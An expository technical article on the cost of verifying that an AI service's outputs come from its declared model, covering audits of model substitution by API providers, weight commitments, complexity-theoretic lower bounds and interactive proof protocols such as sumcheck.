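# The cost of verifying that an AI agent's outputs come from its declared model

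## What is being checked, and how the cost is counted

Inference verification is the checking of a provider's claim that a particular AI model produced a particular output. Most people who use large language models send prompts to a provider that runs the model and charges by the token (a word or a piece of one). An agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls tools along the way, sends many such requests. Verifying a response means checking whether it came from the declared model, meaning the weights, number format, hidden prompts and sampling rule that the provider says it runs.

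*Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a hosted service's model name is a claim without evidence. The client sees only text and some metadata that the provider controls. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider's incentive to bill for Llama-3.1-405B but serve the 70-billion-weight version, or quantize the weights (store them in fewer bits), and keep the savings. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) calls this incentive structural, because smaller models and lower-precision numbers make inference much cheaper and the risk of detection has so far been low.

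Audits have found mismatches between declared models and the outputs of the endpoints that claim to serve them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's released weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints of three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer official models through undocumented routes, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers.

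Neither audit measures how often providers commit fraud, though, because a watermark or a fine-tune can also change the output distribution. Zhang and colleagues distinguish evidence that a service behaves differently from evidence that it runs another model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that routine operations can break the link between a name and a fixed model while the provider believes nothing has changed.

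### The claim as an equation

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language-model inference, writes the claim about a single output as

y = F(W, x, r).

Here y is the output text, W the weights, x the full input and r the random seed for sampling. F is the procedure that produces y from W, x and r: the architecture, the number format with all its rounding, the sampling rule and the stopping rule. Without the stopping rule, every prefix of a valid answer would also be valid, so a provider could cut answers short. If the provider prepends a hidden prompt, x changes, and evidence about the longer sequence proves a different statement from the one the customer cares about.

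Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, using a seed r, so an honest provider can return different answers to the same prompt. Sable derives the seed by hashing a random number from the client together with the prompt, the weights' commitment and the decoding settings. Once those are settled, the provider cannot choose the seed, and only one output y is correct. If the verifier does not know r, it can only check the weaker claim, stated by Cai and colleagues, that the provider's distribution of outputs, given x, equals the declared model's distribution. Checking this takes many samples, because the declared model can also produce unlikely answers. *DiFR* (2025) makes the same distinction between tests of a distribution and checks conditioned on a shared seed.

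A verifier also needs to know which W the equation refers to, and copying tens of gigabytes of weights to every customer is impractical. The usual solution is a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights. One form of commitment is a Merkle root. To build it, the provider splits the weights into blocks and applies a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, to each block. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one string of perhaps 32 bytes is left. Changing a single weight changes the root. With 32 billion weights in blocks of 1,024, the tree of hashes has about 25 levels, so the provider can later prove that a block belongs to the committed model by sending the block with 25 hashes, which total about 800 bytes.

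*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls a commitment "binding" if no efficient adversary can find two different models with the same commitment. This property makes the commitment useful, but it does not identify the model. For open weights, anyone can recompute the root from the published files, and Solberg insists that the verifier must never get it from the server. For closed weights, an unchanged root shows that today's model is the same as yesterday's, but the verifier must take the provider's word for which model it is unless someone trusted has inspected the weights.

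### How much work one honest run takes

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the activations by matrices of weights. Attention compares each token with the tokens before it and uses the results to decide how much information to mix in from each. The layers also apply non-linear operations between these steps, such as rescaling a list or turning scores into proportions, which take little compute. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling rule picks one token.

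The matrix products make the cost easy to estimate. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the rule with a correction for attention:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (attention width).

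Their N leaves out the embedding tables, and the formula ignores normalization and other small terms. (The figure of 6N that also circulates is for training.) For a model of 32 billion weights and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the first term comes to

2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4,096 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

This is the baseline for T, the compute needed to produce the output once by running the declared model. It excludes the second term, attention, which adds only about 4% at this length for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model of about this size with 64 layers and an attention width of 5,120. At 16,384 tokens, attention adds about 17%, because total attention work grows with the square of the length.

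The simple link between T and N does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only a fraction of the weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights but uses 3.3 billion per token, so the rule applies to the 3.3 billion, while the commitment has to cover all 30.5 billion.

Operations are also a poor guide to waiting time. Inference has two phases: prefill, in which the model processes the known tokens of the prompt in parallel, and decode, in which it generates new tokens one at a time. The matrix products cost the same per token in both. In decode, however, the processor must fetch all the weights from memory to produce one token. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) works this out for an ordinary processor with 4-bit weights: 4 operations for every byte it reads, where the machine could sustain 20. It spends most of its time waiting for memory. Erdil (2025),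 in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the relation in a formula for a single device and short contexts:

time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C),

where p is the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests the device handles together and C its arithmetic speed. Providers batch requests because one reading of the weights can serve all of them.

Solberg measured a serving engine for Qwen2.5-32B that takes 1.30 seconds to reach the first new token of a sequence of about 4,096 tokens, roughly a third of a millisecond per prompt token, and then 37.4 milliseconds for each further token. The verifier already has the whole output, so it can process the prompt and answer together in one parallel pass, as the engine does with a prompt, and use the result to check every sampling decision. This form of re-execution takes about T operations but may take far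 less time than the original generation.

### Five costs that are easy to confuse

Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, trace the underlying question to a 1991 paper that described a hypothetical reliable PC monitoring a herd of unreliable supercomputers. The PC's user cares only about how much work the PC does, but whoever owns the supercomputers will ask about other costs, so a claim that verification is "cheap" means little unless it specifies which cost is low. Solberg's figures for running a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B show how much these costs can differ.

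| Cost | What it counts | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's work | Checking the evidence | 18.8 s on one CPU core |
| Provider overhead | Producing the evidence, as a multiple of T | 92.5 s on one GPU, 50 times the inference |
| Setup | Work done once per model or machine | The weight commitment; about 24 minutes of compiling |
| Communication | Evidence sent to the verifier | 134.8 MiB |
| Waiting time | Delay until the verifier can rely on the answer | About 111 s plus the transfer |

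The model produces its answer in 1.86 seconds. The verifier takes 18.8 seconds, about ten times as long, but it runs on a single CPU core while the model runs on a large GPU. If the core performs 10¹¹ operations a second, it does about 2 × 10¹² in that time, under 1% of the baseline. The provider's multiple also depends on the serving program used for comparison. Against a faster one that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, Solberg puts the multiple at about 90 instead of 50 for the same proof.

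Setup time is the part of verification most easily hidden in published comparisons, because it becomes negligible per request when enough requests share it. For zkLLM, an earlier proof system, Solberg lists 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights. That is about one second per request over a thousand requests, but the full 986 seconds for a customer with only one.

### Sub-linear in what?

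Verification is sub-linear when the resources needed for checking grow more slowly than some measure of the original work. The literature uses at least three such measures, and a method can be sub-linear in one but not in another.

A verifier that reads every weight exactly once and does one operation with each does N operations in total. In the example, N is 3.2 × 10¹⁰, about 8,000 times smaller than the T of 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The verifier's work is linear in N but sub-linear in T as answers get longer. For a single token, it would save only half the work. For a short request to a mixture-of-experts model, the check could take more work than running the model, because the request uses few of the weights.

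For its cost to be sub-linear in N, the verifier must leave most of the weights unread. Anchuri and colleagues aim for this with a verifier that holds a commitment and asks the provider to open a small, randomly chosen part of the weights and of the execution trace, the record of intermediate values in the computation.

The work of verification can be counted per request or across all requests. A verifier that replays one request in a hundred does 1% of the total work, but it still does the full work T for each request it checks and learns nothing direct about the other 99. Some older proof systems also saved work only in bulk, which is of little help to someone who wants to check one answer. *Resolving the conflict between generality and plausibility in verified computation* reported as progress that a verifier could save work with a batch of thousands of computations.

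### What it means for a check to be reliable

Completeness means that honest providers pass the check. Floating-point results vary slightly with hardware and batching, so a check that requires an exact match can reject an honest provider. Soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes.

A large soundness error is sometimes tolerable. If a check misses a substituted model 99 times in 100 and the checks are independent, a provider that substitutes on 500 checked requests has only a 0.7% chance of escaping detection on all of them. Anchuri and colleagues rely on this argument for auditing. It doesn't help against a provider that substitutes only once, on the request that matters, because the check would still miss that substitution 99 times in 100.

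The definition of a "false claim" also varies, so two protocols with the same soundness error can offer very different protection. In Anchuri and colleagues' definitions, a claim is false only if the output differs from the correct one by more than a set distance. Their weaker notion, "other-model soundness", covers a provider that honestly runs the wrong model. "Full soundness" covers a provider that may fabricate anything, including the trace, and they leave it as an open problem for language models under their method.

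Guarantees also differ in how powerful a cheater they allow for. Statistical soundness holds even against a provider with unlimited computing power, while computational soundness holds only against providers who cannot break a stated cryptographic assumption. As Thaler explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022), "proofs" of false statements may exist in a computationally sound system, but finding one takes enormous computing power. Sable is computationally sound. Its basic error is 2⁻¹⁰³, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of hashes a cheater can try, so 2⁶⁰ attempts would raise it to about 2⁻⁴³.

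Merkle roots have the same limitation. A 32-byte root is far shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights must share it, and a provider with unlimited computing power could find a second set. A verifier who holds only the root can therefore get at most computational soundness.

### What the verifier holds

A verifier with the model's weights is in the strongest position. With the necessary hardware, it can rerun the model and compare the results without any proof from the provider, though it still needs the seed for sampled outputs. For closed models, few parties besides the provider and perhaps an auditor ever have the weights.

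A verifier with only a commitment depends on the provider for evidence, and can refuse any answer that arrives without it. The evidence may reveal more than intended. Each Sable proof reveals values from many randomly chosen positions in an encoded form of the weights. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a client would have enough of these values to solve for every weight, so he restricts the system to open weights for now.

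The third position is the ordinary customer's, with access only to the output text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) contrasts the "unilateral" audit this customer can run with schemes that need the provider's participation. Gao and colleagues' test is the only defence of its kind in the survey *From Models to Services* (2026) that a customer can run alone. It still needs samples from the reference weights, so somebody must have run the real model. If the model is closed, the customer can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones, and neither this comparison nor the one with reference samples can verify the bill.

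### Three statements that sound alike

The claim "this output is what the declared model gives" means that y = F(W, x, r). This equation relates the output to the input but does not specify how the provider obtained the output. With sampling switched off, a Sable server may store the proof for a repeated prompt and send it again. The output is correct even though the server did not run the model again. Solberg calls this harmless, and a customer who wants the right text will agree. Proving that a provider performed a certain amount of computation requires a different kind of evidence.

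The equation can fail even if the provider ran the declared model, because the provider might shorten or edit the result before sending it.

Neither statement implies that the answer is correct, because the declared model can itself be wrong. The model a proof covers can also differ from the one declared. Sable replaces the usual 16-bit floating-point arithmetic with exact integers and proves the integer computation. On a standard text set, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a provider advertises the original, a proof for the integer version does not show that the output came from the advertised model.

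## Proofs that a checker without help must redo the work

A universal check is a single procedure that works for every declared model. It takes the weights W, the input x, the seed r and a claimed output y, and accepts exactly when y = F(W, x, r). Re-execution is one such check. The verifier runs F, which takes compute T, and compares the result with y. This requires the weights, the full input and a deterministic F, meaning that the seed and the order of the arithmetic leave only one possible output. The verifier does not need to know what any weight does.

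A check that takes less compute than re-running the model has to exploit some fact about the model. If a model always repeated its prompt, comparing two strings would be enough, but that comparison would give wrong verdicts for almost any other model. This suggests that no check works for every model while taking much less compute than re-running it. Complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems require, has several proofs of such limits for a verifier who receives only the output. Interactive proofs, in which the provider helps the verifier, can get around most of these limits. It is less clear how much the limits imply about a real language model.

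### Checking a yes-or-no answer

When a program answers only yes or no, anyone who can check a claimed answer can also compute it. They check the claim "yes", then answer yes if it passes and no if it fails. This takes one check, so a fast way of checking the answer would also be a fast way of computing it.

A short argument shows that no checker can be fast for all programs. Suppose a checker V takes any program P, an input and a step limit t, and always decides correctly whether P answers yes on that input within t steps. Suppose also that V takes at most t/2 steps. We can then build a program D that takes a program P and a limit t. D uses V to find out whether P answers yes within t steps when given its own text and t as input, and then gives the opposite answer.

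When D runs on its own text with a large t, V either accepts or rejects. If V accepts, it certifies that D answers yes, but D answers no. If V rejects, D answers yes, and does so within t steps, because V uses at most half of them and the rest of D is short. V is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

This leaves open whether someone could build a special fast checker for each program. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) ruled this out for some problems with what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. The theorem counts the steps of a multitape Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite control unit and several tapes, which reads and writes one symbol per tape at each step. Let t(n) and u(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n. If t(n)²/u(n) approaches zero as n grows, there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine solves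 within u(n) steps and no machine solves within t(n). The limits must be ones that a machine can keep time by, as powers and exponentials are. For example, if t(n) = n² and u(n) = n⁵, the ratio is 1/n, so some problem can be solved within n⁵ steps but not within n², however specialized the machine.

Like D, the proof uses a diagonal argument. Hartmanis and Stearns give it first for machines that print an endless sequence of binary digits. A master machine works through a list of all machines that obey the limit t(n). It simulates the first one and prints zeros until the simulation has caught up with the current position. Then it prints the opposite of the simulated machine's digit and moves on to the next machine. Its sequence therefore differs from the sequence of every machine on the list in at least one place. The condition includes a square because simulation takes extra time when the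 master machine has a fixed number of tapes and the machines it simulates may have any number. F. C. Hennie and Stearns reduced this overhead to a logarithmic factor a year later.

The theorem is about the worst case. A fast machine could get most digits of the hard sequence right, since many of them are zeros that the master machine prints while it waits. Hartmanis and Stearns also show that packing several tape symbols into one speeds up any machine by any constant factor, so for a single problem their theorem cannot exclude a special-purpose checker that runs in a hundredth of T.

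Both diagonal arguments also assume a deterministic checker, but many practical checks make random choices. No one has even ruled out that randomized algorithms could do every exponential-time computation in polynomial time, though few researchers expect this.

### From Turing machines to language models

The argument about V carries over to language models if they can do whatever Turing machines do. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from the attention and matrix layers described above. A transformer that must answer immediately after reading its input is probably too weak, but one that first generates intermediate tokens, a "chain of thought", is powerful enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. For any Turing machine that runs for at most t(n) steps on inputs of length n, where t(n)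 is at most polynomial, there is a transformer that generates t(n) intermediate tokens and then the machine's output.

Each intermediate token in their construction records one step of the machine: the state it enters, the symbols it writes and the direction each tape head moves. No token holds the whole tape, so the transformer has to recover the symbol under each head. One attention operation averages the earlier moves to find the head's position, and another finds the latest token that wrote there. A small network then computes the next step from the state and the symbols.

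A checker that works for all declared models could also check any Turing machine, because one could translate the machine into a transformer and check that. In the worst case, such a checker needs about t(n) steps.

But that bound counts the machine's steps, while T counts the transformer's operations. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so Merrill and Sabharwal estimate the cost of running the transformer at about n² + t(n)², up to logarithmic factors. When t(n) is at least n, the simulation guarantees only that a universal checker needs about the square root of T. At ordinary lengths, the weights weaken the bound more, because a model with 32 billion weights spends about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations on each token and simulates only one step of a Turing machine with it.

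Some of the loss comes from the particular construction. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) uses fixed-precision numbers and a context window proportional to s(n), the tape space that the Turing machine uses, and its construction needs on the order of t(n) × s(n) tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce the tokens per machine step from order s(n) to order s(n)ᶜ, where c can be made arbitrarily small with enough heads and layers. Their construction only needs attention to positions at certain fixed distances. If the inference program skips all other positions, an honest run should take only slightly more computation than the Turing machine, and the bound for these transformers would come close to T.

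The transformers in these proofs are idealized. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head averages equally over its best matches and can't attend to the current token, that numerical precision grows with the length of the text, and that the model uses a slightly generalized form of normalization. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches a comparable result with weights that take only three values, so the simulation evidently doesn't depend on one number format, but the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. These results concern what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that they do not directly imply that training finds such weights.

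The link between checking and computing also weakens when the output is long. A checker can answer a yes-or-no question with a single check, but using it to produce a long text would mean trying candidates until one passed. Some long answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying two large primes confirms a claimed factorization almost at once, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Matrix products, which make up most of a transformer's work, are also easier to check than to compute.

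If the provider shares the intermediate tokens, the lower bound for the final answer no longer applies, because those tokens are a form of evidence. But checking them all still takes about T operations without a further shortcut.

### The model as a black box

A verifier that can run the model on chosen inputs, but can't use anything about its inner workings, must re-run the model on input x to check that y is its output. Suppose the verifier queries the model on every input except x. Another model could give the same answers to all those queries but a different answer to x. The verifier couldn't tell the two models apart, so it would give the same verdict on y for both and be wrong about one of them. This argument relies on no unproven assumption, and it still holds if the verifier chooses its queries at random.

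It treats the whole response as one query, but language models generate text in a chain of steps, feeding each new token back in as input. A verifier might hope to skip some of these steps with the provider's help. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) studies chained computations whose steps are calls to an oracle, a black box that answers each query in a single step. The verifier may make random choices, call the oracle itself and read parts of a proof string written by a prover. It must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 for some proof string, and reject a false claim with probability at least 2/3 for every proof string.

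DTIME(t) is the class of problems that a machine can decide in order t(n) steps. NTIME(t) is the class in which a machine can confirm a yes answer in that time, given the right hint, called a witness. PCP(a, b) is the class of problems with a verifier that runs for order a steps and reads order b bits of the proof. A superscript names the oracle that all machines can use, poly(t) means any fixed power of t, and o(t) means anything that grows more slowly than t.

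| Oracle | Theorem | Condition on t(n) |
|---|---|---|
| R, a random function | DTIME(t)ᴿ ⊄ PCP(o(t), o(t))ᴿ | At least proportional to n, slower than 2ⁿ |
| R, a random function | NTIME(t)ᴿ ⊄ PCP(poly(t), o(t))ᴿ | At least proportional to n |
| P, a random polynomial of low degree over a finite field | NTIME(t)ᴾ ⊄ PCP(poly(t), o(t))ᴾ | At least proportional to n |
| O, a random presentation of a group | NTIME(t)ᴼ ⊄ PCP(poly(t), o(t))ᴼ | At least proportional to n |

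The top row applies most directly to inference, because F is deterministic and involves no witness. It means that when the oracle is a random function, some problems that take t(n) steps have no verifier that takes substantially fewer, even with a proof to read. The other rows give lower bounds on how much of the proof a verifier must read. Chiesa and Liu prove the deterministic result only for random functions. They also show that all the theorems extend to interactive proofs.

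The hard problem behind the top row resembles token-by-token generation. The computation starts from an n-bit string, queries the random function at n neighbouring strings, and joins the first bits of the answers into a new string. It repeats this t(n)/n times, and the problem is to decide whether the last string equals y. If the verifier rarely checked the step from one particular string to the next, an adversary could change the function there to send the chain back to its start. The claim would then be false, but the verifier would seldom detect this, because the proof and everything else it saw would be the same. So the verifier must check each step with probability at least 1/3, which means that in some run it visits at least a third of the intermediate strings. Chiesa and Liu choose these strings to differ from one another in a fixed fraction of their bits, so writing out the queries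 takes time proportional to t(n).

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) extends the deterministic result to arguments that are only computationally sound, including interactive ones. Even if the verifier's running time and the length of the evidence can grow as any fixed power of t, the number of calls the verifier makes to the random function can't grow more slowly than t. By contrast, short, computationally sound arguments exist for computations that call certain more structured oracles, including one based on low-degree extensions of random functions.

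Each step of a neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions that are known to anyone who has the weights. The network is therefore not a black box to them, and proof systems can use its structure. For computations without an oracle, Chiesa and Liu cite proofs that a verifier can check in time polynomial in n and log t, reading only a constant number of bits of the proof. They caution that results about oracles are generally a poor guide to computation without them. For instance, every problem that a machine can solve in polynomial memory has an interactive proof when there is no oracle, but some such problems have none when there is a random oracle.

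The theorems imply that a proof system can reduce the checker's work only by working with the operations inside each step, and the resources it needs will usually depend on how complicated those operations are. Chiesa and Liu do not settle the case of pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random to any efficient observer.

A customer who sees only text can't use the model's structure. The customer's queries also go to the provider's endpoint, which may not be running the declared model. If the provider substitutes another model on a single prompt, tests on other prompts can't detect it, so statistical tests on text are better suited to finding widespread substitution.

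### All models and one model

A verifier usually cares about one declared model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, rather than all possible transformers. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't apply to a single network with a limited context, because the network has only finitely many possible inputs. Hartmanis and Stearns prove that changing finitely many digits of a sequence never changes its time class, since a machine can keep the changed digits in its finite memory. By the same reasoning, a machine could store the network's answers in a table and look them up. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and prompts of 4,096 tokens, the table would have about 10²¹²⁰⁰ entries. An asymptotic theorem can't rule out such a table, even though it would be too large to build.

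With unlimited context, checking one fixed model can be as hard as checking arbitrary models. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer of finite size that, given the right prompt, computes any computable function nearly as efficiently as transformers of unlimited size can. The prompt acts as the program, so the hard cases for a universal checker become hard prompts for this one model. However, the transformer is built for that purpose, and the proof doesn't extend to trained weights.

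The natural measure of difficulty for one trained network with a fixed context length is circuit size, the smallest number of elementary logic gates that can reproduce its outputs. This measure allows for unlimited setup, because a circuit can have any facts about the weights built in. Showing that a yes-or-no output takes about T operations to check would require a proof that no circuit with far fewer than T gates computes it.

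Complexity theory is nowhere near proving that a checker without help must redo the model's work. Most functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but this counting argument doesn't identify any particular hard function. For explicitly described functions, the best proven lower bounds for unrestricted circuits are only a few gates per input bit. A prompt of 4,096 tokens carries about 70,000 bits, so such a bound would be a few hundred thousand gates. The model performs 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations on a sequence of that length, and each operation takes many gates.

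According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results linking transformers to circuits place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that count their inputs. Membership in TC⁰ limits what a single pass can compute, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of computation for reproducing that pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even the claim that such transformers can't decide whether two points in a network are connected depends on an unproven assumption. Nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

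Progress may well be slow. Diagonal arguments such as Hartmanis and Stearns's generally still work if every machine gains access to the same oracle. For many open questions, including whether P equals NP, the answer is yes with some oracles and no with others, so no argument of that kind can settle them. Circuit lower bounds face the same barrier. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds* (2025) connects it to Missing-String, the task of naming a string that doesn't appear on a given list. A proof that this task takes many lookups yields an oracle with which the small circuits that the lower bound would rule out do exist, so the bound can't hold with every oracle.

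The black-box argument gives a weaker lower bound if the weights are treated as the unknown. Without setup or help, a verifier must read every weight that could alone change the output to be certain of the result, because an unread weight might have a different value. This requires at most N reads, far fewer than the operations in T when the sequence is long. The bound does not apply to a verifier that has already processed the weights during setup.

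## Proof systems in which the provider helps

The diagonal argument requires the program D to run the checker V without help. If V also needs messages from a provider who has run the computation, D has to produce those messages itself. That takes at least as long as the computation, so the contradiction no longer arises. The limits on unaided checkers therefore don't rule out a verifier who questions the provider and does far less work than T.

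In an interactive proof, the provider states a result and the verifier sends random challenges, which the provider must answer. An honest provider can always answer them, while a dishonest one fails with high probability.

### The sumcheck protocol

Most of these systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a verifier check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up. The terms must be the values of a polynomial g at every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means that only the remainder after division by p counts.

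Take p = 101 and

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂.

The four values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 3, so the provider claims that the sum is 4.

In the first round, the provider keeps x₁ as a variable X, adds up the terms for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and sends the resulting polynomial, X + 3X = 4X. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, which they do, since 0 + 4 = 4. It then picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 3, and computes 4·3 = 12. The provider must now prove a smaller claim, that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 12.

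In the second round, the provider sends g(3, X) = 3 + 6X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 9, which add up to 12 as they should. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and computes 3 + 6·5 = 33. It then evaluates g itself at the two challenges, finds g(3, 5) = 3 + 2·3·5 = 33, and accepts because the results match.

Suppose the provider had claimed a sum of 5. Sending 4X would fail at once, because 0 + 4 is not 5. The provider needs another polynomial of degree one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 1 + 3X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and 4X and 1 + 3X meet only at X = 1. If the challenge is 3, the provider must now show that the remaining sum is 1 + 9 = 10, when it is really 12. It might send 3 + 4X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, but that agrees with the true polynomial 3 + 6X only at X = 0. At the challenge 5 it gives 23, but the verifier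 computes g(3, 5) = 33 and rejects.

The lie survives only if one of the two challenges lands on a meeting point, which has a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, the soundness error is at most the sum of g's degrees in its variables, divided by the number of possible challenges (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101, fewer than one lie in 10¹⁸ would get through. The protocol is statistically sound, meaning that extra computing power doesn't help the provider cheat, because the provider has to send each polynomial before it sees the challenge.

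Two variables are too few to save any work. With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier checks only 30 short polynomials and evaluates g once, at a random point. The provider still has to go through all the terms. How much work the verifier saves depends on how quickly it can evaluate g at that point.

### Checking a computation layer by layer

To use sumcheck on a computation, the provider and verifier treat lists of intermediate values as polynomials. For example, the polynomial g above encodes the list (0, 0, 1, 3), with positions numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. This polynomial is the list's multilinear extension, the only polynomial that takes these values at these positions and has degree at most one in each variable. It also has values at points like (3, 5), which correspond to no position in the list.

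These extra points make errors easy to find. If someone changes the last entry from 3 to 4, the extension becomes x₁ + 3·x₁·x₂, which differs from g at the 10,000 of the 10,201 points where neither variable is zero. A verifier who checks one random entry of the list would miss the change 75% of the time, compared with about 2% when checking one random point of the extension.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper from 2008, use this to check any computation written as a layered circuit of additions and multiplications. Each gate combines two values from the layer before it. The verifier works backwards from the output:

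1. It picks a random point and computes the extension of the claimed output there. This gives it one number to check.
2. That number is a weighted sum over all the gates in the layer and all pairs of gates that could feed them. Each term depends on the values of the pair and on whether the circuit really connects it to the gate. The provider and verifier run sumcheck on this sum.
3. The last step of sumcheck requires the extension of the preceding layer at two random points. The verifier can't compute these values without running the circuit, so the provider supplies them, and they become new claims.
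4. The provider describes the extension along the line through the two points, and the verifier picks a random point on that line. One claim about the preceding layer remains, and the process repeats.

A provider that reports a false output must also make a false claim about the next layer, and about each layer after that, unless it gets a lucky challenge. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so the verifier can check that claim alone.

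For a circuit with S gates, depth d (the number of layers) and an input of length n, the verifier's time is n · poly(d, log S), and communication grows as d · poly(log S). The error in the theorem is 1/2 per run, and 40 independent runs would reduce it to about one in 10¹². In the paper's protocol, the honest provider's work is polynomial in S, whereas earlier protocols of this kind needed an honest prover with superhuman computing power even for easy problems.

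The dependence on depth matters because the verifier would save nothing on a computation of T strictly sequential steps, which has a depth of about T. A verifier who already has the generated text can avoid this problem by asking about the parallel pass used in re-execution, rather than about the original generation, in which each token depends on the previous ones. The depth of the circuit for the parallel pass depends mainly on the model's number of layers and grows only slowly with the length of the text. The verifier needs every generated token, including any reasoning that the provider normally hides from customers.

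The weights are a bigger obstacle. The theorem assumes that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit, so that the verifier never has to read all of it, but trained weights have no such short description. If the verifier treats the weights as part of the input, its work grows at least linearly with N, which can still be much less than T for a long text. Alternatively, it can process the circuit before the input arrives and keep only a short summary. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a summary works for only one run. It holds values at secret random points, which the provider learns during the run.

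*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied the layered protocol to three- and four-layer neural networks that recognized handwritten digits or speech sounds. The verifier knows the weights and evaluates the extension of each weight matrix itself. Verification took 8 to 80 times less time than running the network, and the two parties exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. Larger batches reduce the verifier's work per input, because reading the weights takes the same work however many inputs are in the batch.

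These savings required a change to the network itself. All numbers had to be integers modulo a prime, and squaring, which is a polynomial, replaced the usual non-linear operations. The only exception was the last layer, where the provider sent the inputs to the final operation and the verifier computed the result. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, addresses the mismatch between this arithmetic and floating-point numbers by allowing each check a tolerance δ. If the provider's first claim is wrong by Δ, the soundness error depends on δ/Δ, so large errors are easier to catch than small ones. Quantized weights could therefore be harder to catch, since their results may be close to the correct ones.

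### Committing to an encoded trace

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol removes the dependence on depth. The provider encodes the execution trace as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer string that spreads any error across many places. The encoding is needed because checking a few random steps of the original trace would almost certainly miss a single false step among 10¹⁴. With the PCP, if the claim is false, a verifier who reads a few randomly chosen places rejects it with a probability of at least 1/2, whatever string the provider wrote.

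The encoded trace is too long to send. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) points out that the provider can't just answer questions about it either, because a dishonest provider could make up each answer after hearing the question and succeed every time. The provider must fix the whole encoded trace before it hears any questions. Kilian used a Merkle tree for this, and *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange. The provider sends the root of a tree built over the encoded trace. The verifier sends random bits that determine which positions it will read. The provider reveals the values at those positions, along with the hashes that link them to the root. The verifier checks the hashes, then applies the PCP's test to the values.

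Even if the encoded trace has 2⁶⁰ entries, opening one of them takes only 60 hashes. Apart from reading the statement it is checking, the verifier's total work is polylogarithmic in T, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of log T. This growth rate doesn't guarantee little work at any particular size. For T = 2.6 × 10¹⁴, the eighth power of log₂ T is about a tenth of T, and the ninth power is five times T.

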